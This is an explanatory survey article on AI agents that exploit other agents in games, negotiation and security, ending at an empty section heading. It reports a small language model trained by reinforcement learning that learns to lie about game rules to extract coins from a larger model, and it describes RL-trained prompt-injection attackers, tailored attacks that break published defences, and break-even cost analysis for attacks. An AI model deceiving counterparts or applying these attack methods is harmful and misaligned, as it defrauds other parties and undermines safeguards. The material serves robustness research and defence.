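# AI Agents That Exploit Other AI Agents in Negotiation, Markets, Trading and Cybersecurity

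## What does it mean for one AI agent to exploit another?

An AI agent is a software system that acts on its own toward a goal. It might place bids, send messages, run code or move pieces on a board, and it chooses each new action based on the result of the last one. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, which developers often train with reinforcement learning (RL), a trial-and-error method in which actions that earn more reward become more likely.

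One agent exploits another when it profits from a particular weakness in the other's policy. The first agent is called the exploiter and the second the victim. An exploiter may be much weaker overall than its victim. Researchers studying games made the idea precise, and they usually call an exploiter an "adversarial policy".

### Measuring a weakness

Game theory has a precise measure for two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. It rests on two quantities. The best response to a policy is the policy that earns the most against it, provided that it stays fixed. The value of the game is what a player earns on average when both sides play perfectly. Exploitability is the gap between them:

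exploitability of a policy = best response's average payoff against it − value of the game

A policy with an exploitability of zero concedes nothing extra to anyone, including an opponent who knows it completely.

Rock-paper-scissors makes the arithmetic easy. Let a win count 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so that the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always makes the same move then fares as follows:

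| Opponent always plays | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Rock | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Scissors | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Paper is the best response to the player who favours rock, whose exploitability is 0.25 points a round. A player who picks each move at random a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. A player who always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, because always playing scissors wins every round. But always playing scissors loses on average to the player who favours rock. Exploiters are often fragile in this way because they do well against one opponent by using a strategy that is weaker against others.

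Language models have shown the same weakness. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) set several versions of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 against a simple program that could read the model's probabilities for its next move and play whatever was most likely to beat it. The 70-billion-parameter chat version lost 67.1% of rounds and won 17.0%, which puts its exploitability at about 0.5 or more, twice that of the player in the table. The same model before its chat training lost 49.4% and won 34.4%. Newer models do better, at least against less informed opponents. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used bots that looked for patterns in their opponent's past moves over 300 rounds. Against the two hardest bots, human players and OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B won less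 often than random play would, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won slightly more often. These bots saw only the history of the game, so the study doesn't show how the newer models would do against a program that could read their probabilities.

In large games such as Go, which has roughly 10^170 decision points, nobody can calculate a best response exactly. Researchers instead train an agent against the policy in question and treat its winnings as a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach on games small enough to check, including Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. There, a player close to perfect play won 0.72 units a game from an ordinary RL agent. An opponent trained specifically against that agent won about 2.2 units a game, averaged over the two seats, so the near-perfect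 player had exposed only about a third of the agent's weakness.

Timbers and colleagues note in the same paper that exploitability doesn't measure how hard it is to find a winning line of play. A strong chess program with a single beatable line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, because a perfect opponent beats either one every time. The researchers therefore suggest measuring how much training an exploiter needs as well as how much it wins.

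### The attack on KataGo

The founding case is an attack on KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far above the level of the best humans. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo was a frozen victim, meaning that its policy did not change while the exploiters trained against it. The researchers could run its network on any position but did not use its weights, and their agents had no powers beyond those of a normal player.

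Their first exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, through something close to a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the exploiter more points. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that blocked such passes. The exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, although the patch had barely changed KataGo's general strength (the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one).

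So they repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a different attack. A Go expert on the team analysed one game move by move. The exploiter opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move. At move 20 the exploiter began a small group of stones that would normally be judged dead. From move 74 it used them to start an encirclement, and over more than a hundred moves it gradually surrounded a KataGo group that had formed a closed loop. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the loop with a straightforward move that a person with a few months' practice might have found. It played elsewhere, and the exploiter captured the loop and won the game. In such games KataGo's win estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that programs of this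 type struggle to judge groups that form a loop, which are very rare in normal play.

The second exploiter won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It won 95.7% against the patched version at the same setting. The exploiter won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won 82% of 50 games against a million steps per move and 72% of 50 games against ten million, a setting at which one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

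Yet the exploiter was a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. That rank may understate its strength, because it chose its moves assuming its opponent would play like KataGo, which humans don't. The researchers doubt that a better model of humans would have helped it much. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The team's Go expert, however, studied the game records, learned to build the trap himself, and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS.

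The Go work applied a method that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues developed on simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In their experiments, a blocker that never stood up stopped a runner in 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The runner won 99% of the time once it could no longer see its opponent's position. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that later retraining narrowed KataGo's flaw without removing it.

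### Telling an exploit from strength

A 97% win rate against KataGo does not by itself show exploitation. A more efficient way to train a Go program might have produced a better player than KataGo, and Wang and colleagues write that they would hesitate to call such a result an attack. They looked instead for non-transitivity. In an ordinary ranking, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Here the exploiter beat KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur, and amateurs beat the exploiter. No single scale of skill can account for all three results, so the exploiter's advantage must come from something specific to KataGo.

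Three explanations for a win are easy to confuse, and they predict different things once something about the contest changes:

| Why A beats B | A against other opponents | A in a different task | A after a repair to one flaw in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is stronger overall | Beats those that B beats | Usually still beats B | Still wins |
| A is a specialist, better at this one task | Beats those that B beats | Loses to B or cannot take part | Still wins |
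| A exploits a flaw in B | Loses to some that B beats | Has no advantage | Loses until it finds another flaw |

KataGo is a specialist that only plays Go, and a general-purpose agent can do many things that it cannot. Within Go, however, the ranking is consistent. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo is stronger than professionals too. Losing to a specialist and having an exploitable flaw require different remedies. A company whose agent keeps losing to a specialist needs a better agent for that task. An agent with an exploitable flaw may be good otherwise, and a larger model may have the same flaw.

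The result of the non-transitivity test depends on the choice of third player. The Go expert who learned the trap is better than ordinary amateurs, so a test with an amateur as the third player would show no circle, while a test with a top professional would. Mild circles also arise without any glaring flaw, particularly in games with hidden information such as poker, where different styles of play can suit different opponents. The test is most convincing when the gap is extreme, as it was in Go. Repairing the flaw, where possible, gives more direct evidence. After the pass rule was added, KataGo was about as strong as before, but one exploiter went from winning almost every game to winning none, which is hard to explain unless its success had come entirely from that flaw.

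### When both sides can gain

Outside board games, many contests are not zero-sum. Suppose a seller has paid $60 for an item and a buyer would pay at most $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and the $40 gap is the surplus that a deal divides. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which language-model agents haggle over real consumer products, describes its setting as zero-sum. That is fair for the price of a completed sale, but either side can also fail to close a deal that would have helped both, and then neither gets any of the surplus.

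The definition of exploitability does not work here because there is no longer one agreed value of the game to subtract, and the best response to a sensible policy may be very profitable. It is reasonable for a seller to take $61 rather than lose the sale, but a buyer who knows this can offer $61 and keep $39 of the surplus. Gleave and colleagues limited their robot experiments to zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative settings such as driving.

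A more useful measure is how much an agent loses compared with walking away, because no theory of fair division can justify a deal that leaves an agent worse off than no deal. Zhu and colleagues told each buyer agent its budget and each seller agent its wholesale cost, with instructions to refuse any deal beyond that limit. Some agents accepted such deals anyway. Some buyers also paid more than the retail price, which can happen even within budget. The budget is therefore not always the right limit, since a buyer who could have got the same product elsewhere at the listed price would have done better to walk away.

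Such a loss reveals a flaw in the victim, but it is an exploit only if the other side has learned to cause it. Looking only for such losses also misses any exploit that keeps the price within the acceptable range. For example, a seller agent that reliably drops its price by $15 whenever a buyer claims to have a rival offer may still profit on every sale. Detecting this exploit requires comparing what the seller earns from ordinary buyers with what it earns from the buyer who makes the claim. A buyer running a more capable model may also get a better price from this seller, but if it gets better prices from every other seller too, the reason is general negotiating skill rather than an exploit.

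### Where deployed agents compete

Both yardsticks are needed because the contests between deployed agents differ in what there is to lose. In negotiation, agents for a buyer and a seller settle a price, and the walk-away point sets the baseline. In online marketplaces, a shopping agent also has to read listings and messages that the other side wrote, so its weakness may be in how it handles text rather than how it bargains. In automated trading, programs send orders to an exchange, and an exploiter can influence what a rival program sees only by placing orders of its own. In cybersecurity, one agent tries to get into a computer system while another tries to keep it out, and the defender can lose control of the system. In bot detection, a website's detector sorts visitors into people and programs, while bots are built to pass as people. The detector cannot walk away, because letting a visitor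 through unclassified has the same effect as classifying it as a person.

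## How is an agent trained to beat one particular opponent?

KataGo's exploiters came out of a training recipe that researchers have since applied to card games, fighting games and language models. Most of it is ordinary reinforcement learning. It produces an exploiter instead of a better all-round player because of who the agent practises against and what earns it a reward. The steps are:

1. Get access to the victim, or to a stand-in that behaves like it.
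2. Freeze it.
3. Have the exploiter play against it thousands or millions of times.
4. Reward the exploiter for its own gain and nothing else.
5. Begin with a weak version of the victim and raise its strength in stages.
6. Test the finished exploiter on opponents it never met in training.

Several of the projects described below skip the staged strengthening or the final test.

### Victim-play and the staged curriculum

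KataGo learned Go by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. Wang and colleagues adapted this method to train an exploiter against a frozen KataGo, which they call victim-play. This required two changes. They trained the exploiter only on data from its own turns, since data from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. They also changed its search. A Go program chooses a move by simulating how the game might continue, and during self-play it can assume that its opponent would choose as it does. The exploiter instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It did not reproduce KataGo's own search, because that would have multiplied the compute it needed by the size of that search. The exploiter still beat KataGo when KataGo used search.

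Training is hardest at the start, because a player with random weights loses almost every game against KataGo whatever it does and so learns very little from the results. The exploiter's network began this way partly because the researchers' rules of access did not allow copying KataGo's weights, and partly because a fresh network is more likely to come across odd weaknesses than to turn into another strong Go player. To make learning possible, the researchers trained it against progressively stronger opponents, using the checkpoints (copies of the network saved throughout training) that KataGo's developers publish. The exploiter started against an early checkpoint that played without search and moved on to a later one whenever its win rate passed a set threshold. Once it was beating the strongest network, the researchers let KataGo search more, up to 131,072 steps per move for the exploiter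 that learned the loop trap. The exploiter also used KataGo's network design, in which the network learns to predict details such as which player will end up owning each point on the board, so it learned something about Go even from lost games.

The exploiter's attack changed between stages, rather than just improving. An attack that worked on an early checkpoint did poorly against later ones. The attack on the final network worked well on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on the earliest one. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that different checkpoints have their own weaknesses. The early stages probably helped the exploiter get started more than they taught it the final exploit.

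### Why a frozen opponent makes the problem easier

In a two-player game, what happens next depends on both players. Write s for the current situation, a for the exploiter's action, b for the victim's action and s′ for the situation that follows. The rules of the game give a probability P(s′ | s, a, b) for each possible next situation. A frozen victim chooses b with probabilities π_victim(b | s) that never change, so the exploiter can average over the victim's choices:

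P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_victim(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

The new probabilities P′ depend only on the situation and the exploiter's own action, and the same averaging works for the reward. The victim is now part of the environment, so the exploiter faces a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem that RL algorithms were designed to solve.

Suppose a frozen seller agent is asking $90. When a buyer claims to have a rival offer, the seller drops to $75 eight times out of ten and otherwise holds firm, so the claim saves the buyer $12 on average. The buyer can learn this by making the claim repeatedly and counting how often the price drops, without knowing why the seller gives way.

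The argument still holds when the victim has hidden information or memory. The exploiter may not see the victim's cards, but the deal is just another random event in the environment. A language model's reply depends on everything said so far, so s has to include the whole conversation. The argument fails only if the victim keeps learning, because π_victim then changes during training, and so does the problem the exploiter is trying to solve.

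Freezing the victim removes much of what makes strategic games hard. A good poker player has to bluff at the right frequency, because opponents would exploit a predictable pattern. A frozen opponent cannot adapt, so there is always a best response that uses no randomness. The exploiter also only needs to learn the situations that can arise against this victim. Freezing helps even more with three or more players. An equilibrium is then very hard to compute and playing one no longer guarantees a safe result, but responding to two frozen opponents is still a single-agent problem.

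### Solly and its best-response agents

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned Liar's Poker by self-play. Each player holds a private hand of digits and bids on how many times a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. When all the other players challenge, the digits are counted, and the bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid was right or pays each of them one unit if it was wrong. The researchers used a small version in which each player holds three digits from 1 to 3. In the three-player game, Solly won 54% of 100 hands against pairs of people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street, but the sample is too small to show that Solly was better.

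They then froze Solly at various points in its training and trained agents to beat each frozen copy. In the three-player game, one learner faced two copies of Solly. Because the frozen opponents did not change, the researchers judged a compact network sufficient and gave each learner three hidden layers of 64 units and a million steps of play. They trained a separate learner for each seat, and the seat made no material difference.

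Against a Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, these learners won about 1.0 unit a round, where winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Against later versions they won only about 0.25, so self-play had removed most but not all of Solly's weakness. Three copies of Solly playing one another would average zero across the seats, so the 0.25 is what the learners gained by training against Solly. In the two-player game, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against a best-response agent trained against it.

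These figures are only lower bounds. A network with hidden layers four times as large won no more, so network size was not limiting the learners.

Agents with more varied training also lose to an exploiter that practices against them for long enough. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same test to agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter. It freezes the highest-rated agent from each of several training methods and trains a new agent against it until the new agent stops improving. Methods such as League and PSRO, in which an agent trains against a pool of opponents instead of only its latest self, produced agents that were harder to exploit, but the exploiter still ended up winning more than half its rounds against every one of them.

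### A small language model exploits GPT-OSS-120B

The same method works when the contest consists mainly of talk. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each round, the game deals each player a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players take turns sending one message each, which may say anything, and then simultaneously claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game splits the coins in proportion to the claims. Both hands and claims become public before the next round, so a player who lies can expect the other to find out.

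The players do best together if they report their hands honestly and give all ten coins to whoever values them more. One player then earns 100 points and the other nothing, and as the luck evens out each averages 50 a round. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Piche and colleagues trained agents of both kinds and paired them:

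| Pairing | Average points per round |
|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 each |
| Two cooperative agents | 49.9 each |
| Greedy agent against cooperative agent | 50.6 for the greedy agent, 17.5 for the cooperative one |

The two kinds of agent differed only in their reward. Agents rewarded for their own points became greedy, and those rewarded for the sum of both players' points became cooperative. A cooperative agent that claimed all ten coins whenever it held the better hand would average at least 25 against a greedy one. The cooperative agents in the table averaged only 17.5, so they gave up coins even in rounds when they valued them more than their opponents did.

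In the exploitation experiment, the learner was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. The frozen victim was GPT-OSS-120B, which has roughly 17 times as many parameters. It ran at its low reasoning setting, which limits how much it works through before answering. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Training used groups of games with the same deals and reinforced the learner's choices in games that scored above the group's average. The reward was the learner's own points, with later rounds counting slightly less, and had no term for deception or harm to the other side.

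In results averaged over three runs, Qwen did badly at first but began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after roughly 50 training steps, or about 3,200 games at 64 games per step. From then on, its reward kept rising as the victim's fell. Qwen probably learned this quickly because the proportional split gives both players some reward in almost every round, so the learner gets a signal even when it bargains badly. A random Go player facing KataGo gets almost no signal. Qwen could also hold a conversation from the start, and it didn't need weaker versions of the victim to practise on.

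Qwen learned, among other things, to lie about the rules. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B held rock and Qwen held scissors, but Qwen claimed that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to Qwen, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with such claims. In the recorded exchange, it worked through arithmetic about the coins and did not consider whether Qwen might be deceiving it.

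This looks like an exploit rather than general bargaining strength. When Piche and colleagues trained models by self-play on the same game with the same kind of reward, the agents reported their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins anyway. The false rule appeared when the learner trained against a victim that believed it. The same training produced no exploit against a frozen agent that punished greed, and the learner cooperated instead. The experiment leaves open how much the result depends on the low reasoning setting. The lie contradicts a rule that every language model has learned, and a model with more room to reason might well detect it.

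The researchers repeated the experiment against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model available only through OpenAI's paid interface, also at low reasoning effort. The learner began to exploit it after about 150 steps, three times as many as before, and the gap again kept growing. GPT-5 nano accepted the same false claim about the hands. The repeat cost about $300 in fees and took 56 hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics chip. Because of the expense and the provider's rate limits, the researchers did only one run. Three runs might have shown a different delay, but the direction of the result matches the first experiment. Both exploited models date from 2025, and neither was its maker's strongest.

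### What different levels of access allow

Piche and colleagues could practise against both victims as much as they could afford to. An exploiter's builder often has less than that:

| Access to the victim | What the builder can do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Run a private copy, read its exact probabilities, or compute which inputs would change its behaviour | Computing costs; the deployed agent may differ from the public model |
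| Unlimited queries | Practise against the real victim until the exploiter wins | Fees and rate limits; the provider may replace the model during training |
| A few paid encounters | Estimate the victim's habits, or build a stand-in and practise on that | Too little data to train on the victim itself; stand-ins are inexact |
| None | Train on a similar agent and hope that the exploit transfers | The weakness may belong to the training victim alone |

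The victim's weights are useful mainly because they let the exploiter practice against a private copy without paying fees. The exploiter in Trust-and-Split used GPT-OSS-120B's public weights only for this. In very simple games, reading the victim's probabilities can make training unnecessary, as it did for the program that beat Llama 3.1 at rock-paper-scissors.

Paid queries are enough to train an exploiter against newer commercial models too. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained by RL to write prompt injections, text placed where an agent will read it and mistake it for instructions. Its targets became harder in stages, because an attacker that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. When it reached one of the late targets, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra (2026), it already succeeded within ten attempts in 6.1% of cases, and further training on Terra raised this to 45.0%.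 The budget did not cover training on Sol, a model in the same family that is more robust and considerably more expensive to query. The researchers instead tested the Terra attacker on Sol unchanged, and it succeeded within ten attempts in 7.3% of cases.

A builder can still learn an opponent's habits from a handful of encounters. *SAGE* (2026) presents a card-playing agent that continually updates its estimate of its opponent's style, and it reached a confident estimate within fifteen games. It won steadily against an opponent that hoarded high cards and against one that always matched its bid to the prize. It gained much less against opponents that played randomly or close to the game-theoretic optimum, since they had few habits to find.

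Even fewer observations can be enough when the choice is simple. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six language models a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so a predictable player loses out. He used half of each model's answers to a given prompt (five answers, for the commercial models) to calculate the single best reply, then scored that reply on the other half. Although each model could call a random-number tool to make itself less predictable, the calculated opponent earned about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its gain was indistinguishable from zero against GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which used the tool on most turns. Foster calculated the replies from recorded answers and leaves open whether a live agent would learn the same patterns during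 play.

A builder who can watch an opponent but not practise against it at length can make a copy to practise against instead. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of copying with 75 hidden programs that play five different games. Twelve language models watched each program play, and could write test opponents to draw out particular behaviour, before writing code that acted the same way. The best model, GPT-5, closed 72% of the gap between a simple starter program and the hidden one, and the weakest closed 34%. The test opponents mostly helped the stronger models, which designed more informative ones. How well a hidden program played was almost unrelated to how hard it was to copy.

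Models then wrote strategies against some of these programs. Win rates were lowest when the model knew only the rules, higher when it had the reconstructed code, and highest when it had the program's real source code. Even an imperfect reconstruction helped, and weak models gained the most from it. The hidden programs were easy to study in one respect, because they never adapted or disguised how they played.

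Low-budget attacks on well-defended agents can fail completely. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes from a simple automated search for prompt injections against agents that operate a web browser. The search used five queries per case and cost up to $25. The paper points out that a fully trained attacker would make orders of magnitude more queries, so the result is weak evidence about what such an attacker could do.

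### Testing on opponents the exploiter has never met

The last step of the recipe shows what the exploiter can do without access to its target, and it helps to separate an exploit from general skill. The KataGo exploiter rarely beat other superhuman Go programs, so its exploit was mostly specific to KataGo.

Results for prompt injection are more mixed. *AutoPI* (2026) tested the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* on models it had not been trained against, and it did much better than a fixed baseline text on one model but barely better on another. On Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, the attacker succeeded in 42.6% of the test scenarios at the first attempt, compared with 10.4% for the baseline. On Claude Haiku 5.5, it succeeded in 5 of 97 scenarios, and the baseline succeeded in 4.

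Held-out opponents need to differ enough from the training opponent to show whether an agent has learned general bargaining skill. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains a seller agent against one saved checkpoint of a buyer agent, number 60 in its training run, and then tests it on a mixture of checkpoints 50, 60 and 70. This is a better test than using checkpoint 60 alone, but the three buyers come from the same training run and may well share habits, so a seller that had learned to exploit those habits could still pass. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a harder test. Its bargaining agent, which has 30 billion parameters, did well against stronger opponents that it had never met in training, which points to general bargaining skill.

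## When does a cheap specialist beat an expensive generalist?

An exploiter is a specialist tuned to a single opponent, and it can cost far less to build than that opponent did. Whether it is worth building depends on how much each success earns and how many encounters it gets before someone fixes the flaw it exploits. The attacks on KataGo are a good first example because the researchers published how much compute both sides used.

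### What the attacks on KataGo cost

Wang and colleagues estimated that training KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is the work one Nvidia V100 data-centre chip does in a day.

| Exploiter | Victim's setting | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training compute | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing exploit | Unpatched, no search | 20.4 | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| Loop exploit, early version | Patched, 4,096 steps per move | 749.6 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
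| Loop exploit, later version | Patched, 4,096 steps per move | 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 94% |
| Loop exploit, final version | Patched, 4,096 steps per move | 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The final loop exploiter took 109 times as much compute to train as the passing exploiter. It trained on 11 times as many games (about 1.01 million, against 91,800), and each game took about ten times as much compute (roughly 190 GPU-seconds, against 19). KataGo searches to choose its own moves in every training game, so the compute per game rises in proportion to the number of steps it searches, which grew steeply in the later stages of training. That is why the loop exploiter used 14% of KataGo's training compute but fewer than 2% as many games.

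The last 1,017 GPU-days of training added less than two points to the exploiter's win rate. The 457 GPU-days before that had added 29 points, while raising its training compute from 4.7% to 7.6% of KataGo's. Much of the later training was against a KataGo that searched more than 4,096 steps, so it probably helped the exploiter more at those higher settings. An attacker who only wanted to beat the 4,096-step version could have stopped after using about half the compute.

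### Why the cost ratio doesn't settle the matter

The ratio of the attacker's compute to the victim's depends heavily on how much training the victim's developers gave it. KataGo was already beating ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after 513 GPU-days. The final loop exploiter used 2,223 GPU-days, which is more than four times that amount but 14% of KataGo's full training budget.

An attacker cares about how much an exploit costs and how much money it brings in, not about the ratio, because KataGo's developers and volunteers have already supplied the compute that trained it. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour for a V100, the passing exploit cost about $490 and the final loop exploit about $53,000. A small firm could afford either, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used either weakness before, even though KataGo had been public since 2019. A likely reason is that beating a free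 Go program brings in little money.

Even an exploit that costs as much as the victim's whole training run may be profitable if the victim handles enough money.

### The break-even point

Four quantities decide whether an attack pays:

- F, the fixed cost of building the exploiter
- q, the share of encounters in which it succeeds
- g, the gain from each success
- c, the cost of each encounter, successful or not

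On average an encounter earns q × g and costs c, so after n encounters the attacker's profit is

profit = n × (qg − c) − F

Setting the profit to zero gives the number of encounters needed to recover the fixed cost:

n = F / (qg − c)

The attack can be profitable only if the success rate q is above c/g. At or below that rate, the attacker makes no profit on the average encounter, so no number of encounters can recover F.

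The cost c should include expected penalties as well as running costs. Suppose each encounter costs one cent in model fees and carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing an account worth $40. The expected penalty is four cents, so c is five cents.

With the illustrative assumptions F = $10,000, g = $2 and c = $0.05, the attack needs a success rate above 2.5%. The highest and lowest rates in the table are loss rates from marketplace experiments described in a later section, and the others are intermediate values.

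| Success rate q | Average profit per encounter | Encounters to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | $0.292 | about 34,000 |
| 10% | $0.15 | about 67,000 |
| 5% | $0.05 | 200,000 |
| 3% | $0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5% | −$0.04 | never |

The attacker in the bottom row would lose four cents per encounter even if training the exploiter cost nothing. That attack is profitable only if the cost per encounter falls below one cent or the gain per success rises above $10. The number of encounters needed to break even also climbs steeply near the threshold, so a modest improvement in the victim can make an attack unprofitable even if it still sometimes succeeds.

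Researchers often count an attack as successful if any of 10 or 25 attempts works. When a published success rate is measured this way, c in the formula has to cover all of those attempts.

### Selecting tactics raises the success rate

An attacker can test the available tactics and keep only the best one. Suppose nine tactics work 0.5% of the time and a tenth works 17.1% of the time. Their average is about 2.2%, which is below the 2.5% threshold, so an attacker who used them all equally would lose money indefinitely. Trying each one 200 times costs about $100 at five cents an encounter. The good tactic would succeed about 34 times and each of the others about once, so the attacker could drop the other nine and break even after about 34,000 encounters. With fewer trials, or with tactics whose success rates are closer together, the best result may be due to luck, and the attacker would have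 to test that tactic again.

The same reasoning explains why a defence can look strong in testing and fail in use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but those figures came from fixed lists of known attacks or from generic attack programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead ran a loop that proposed attacks, scored them against the specific defence and built the next round on the best ones. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

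One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Success rates were as low as 1% for a standard set of attacks and above 95% for the tailored search. One successful injection presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's request, so repeating the request doesn't help. At the assumed prices above, an attack with a 1% success rate never pays for itself, while one with a 95% rate does after about 5,400 encounters.

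The study gives no basis for keeping F at $10,000 in that comparison. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of compute, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not what breaking it would cost. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, who together found an attack in every one of a selected set of scenarios. The automated search found one in 69% of them. Human attackers may well be the better choice for a single valuable target, but hiring 500 people would be expensive if each win were worth only $2.

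### How attack costs change with the size of the victim

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to exploit, so it is unclear whether deployed models will become safer as they grow. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on text classifiers built on language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The attack adds a few words of gibberish to a text and adjusts them until the classifier changes its answer. Among models with no safety training, size helped on some tasks and not on others. When judging film reviews, the smallest model was fooled almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, one model was easier to fool than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters.

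Howe and colleagues then hardened the classifiers with adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack the current version of a model and train it on the results. They asked how much compute an attacker needs to keep a success rate of 2% as the defender spends more. The relationship is roughly a power law:

attack compute ∝ (defence compute)^s

Howe and colleagues found that s was below 1 at every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who quadrupled the training compute would only force the attacker to double the attack compute. The curves also moved in the defender's favour as models grew, and the researchers think that attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it.

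The attacker's advantage is smaller than an exponent below 1 suggests. The researchers optimised the gibberish separately for each text, so the attacker's compute counts towards c and is spent again on every attack. The defender does adversarial training once and spreads that compute over every text the classifier will ever see. The defender would lose this advantage against an attack that, once found, works on many inputs, as the loop trap does in Go. Adversarial training also protected mainly against the kind of attack used in it. Models trained against gibberish at the end of a text gained little protection against gibberish at the beginning, whatever their size.

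Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the adversarial-training data and estimated that the compute needed to push attack success below 10% grows as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger would need about four times as much defence compute. Training compute grows faster than that, so defence would take up a shrinking share of the total. The estimate covers one family of classifiers and comes from a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. His survey of earlier work found no consistent relation between model size and resistance to jailbreaks. In one study, robustness did not vary with size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and in another, larger models could be jailbroken with fewer malicious examples than smaller ones.

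Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that all attacks take the same amount of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to jailbreak a model on half of a set of harmful requests, using versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. An attack that uses the model's weights to optimise a string of gibberish needed 20 trillion operations against the smaller model and 400 trillion against the larger one, a 20-fold rise. An attack that picks at random from eight stock disguises, such as a role-play or an encoded request, went from 8.2 trillion to 22.8 trillion. That is only a 2.8-fold rise, and it is partly because a larger model takes more computation to run. Within ten attempts, the stock disguises still worked on 94% of requests to the larger model.

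Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers would choose attacks by return on investment. If so, they would use the workable attack that needs the least compute, and a defence that multiplies the compute needed for the more demanding attack by 20 would change little. The compute needed depends on a model's training as well as its size. In Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, the stock disguises needed 52.4 trillion operations after the first stage of safety and instruction training but only 25.7 trillion after the last.

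To avoid the cost of attacking the larger model directly, they also optimised gibberish against the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used it unchanged on Qwen3-8B, a newer model 16 times the size. The success rate levelled off at 15% of requests, and more computation did not raise it. That is a weak result on a jailbreak benchmark, but at the prices assumed above, an attacker would make money at any rate over 2.5%.

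### Weak attackers against much stronger targets

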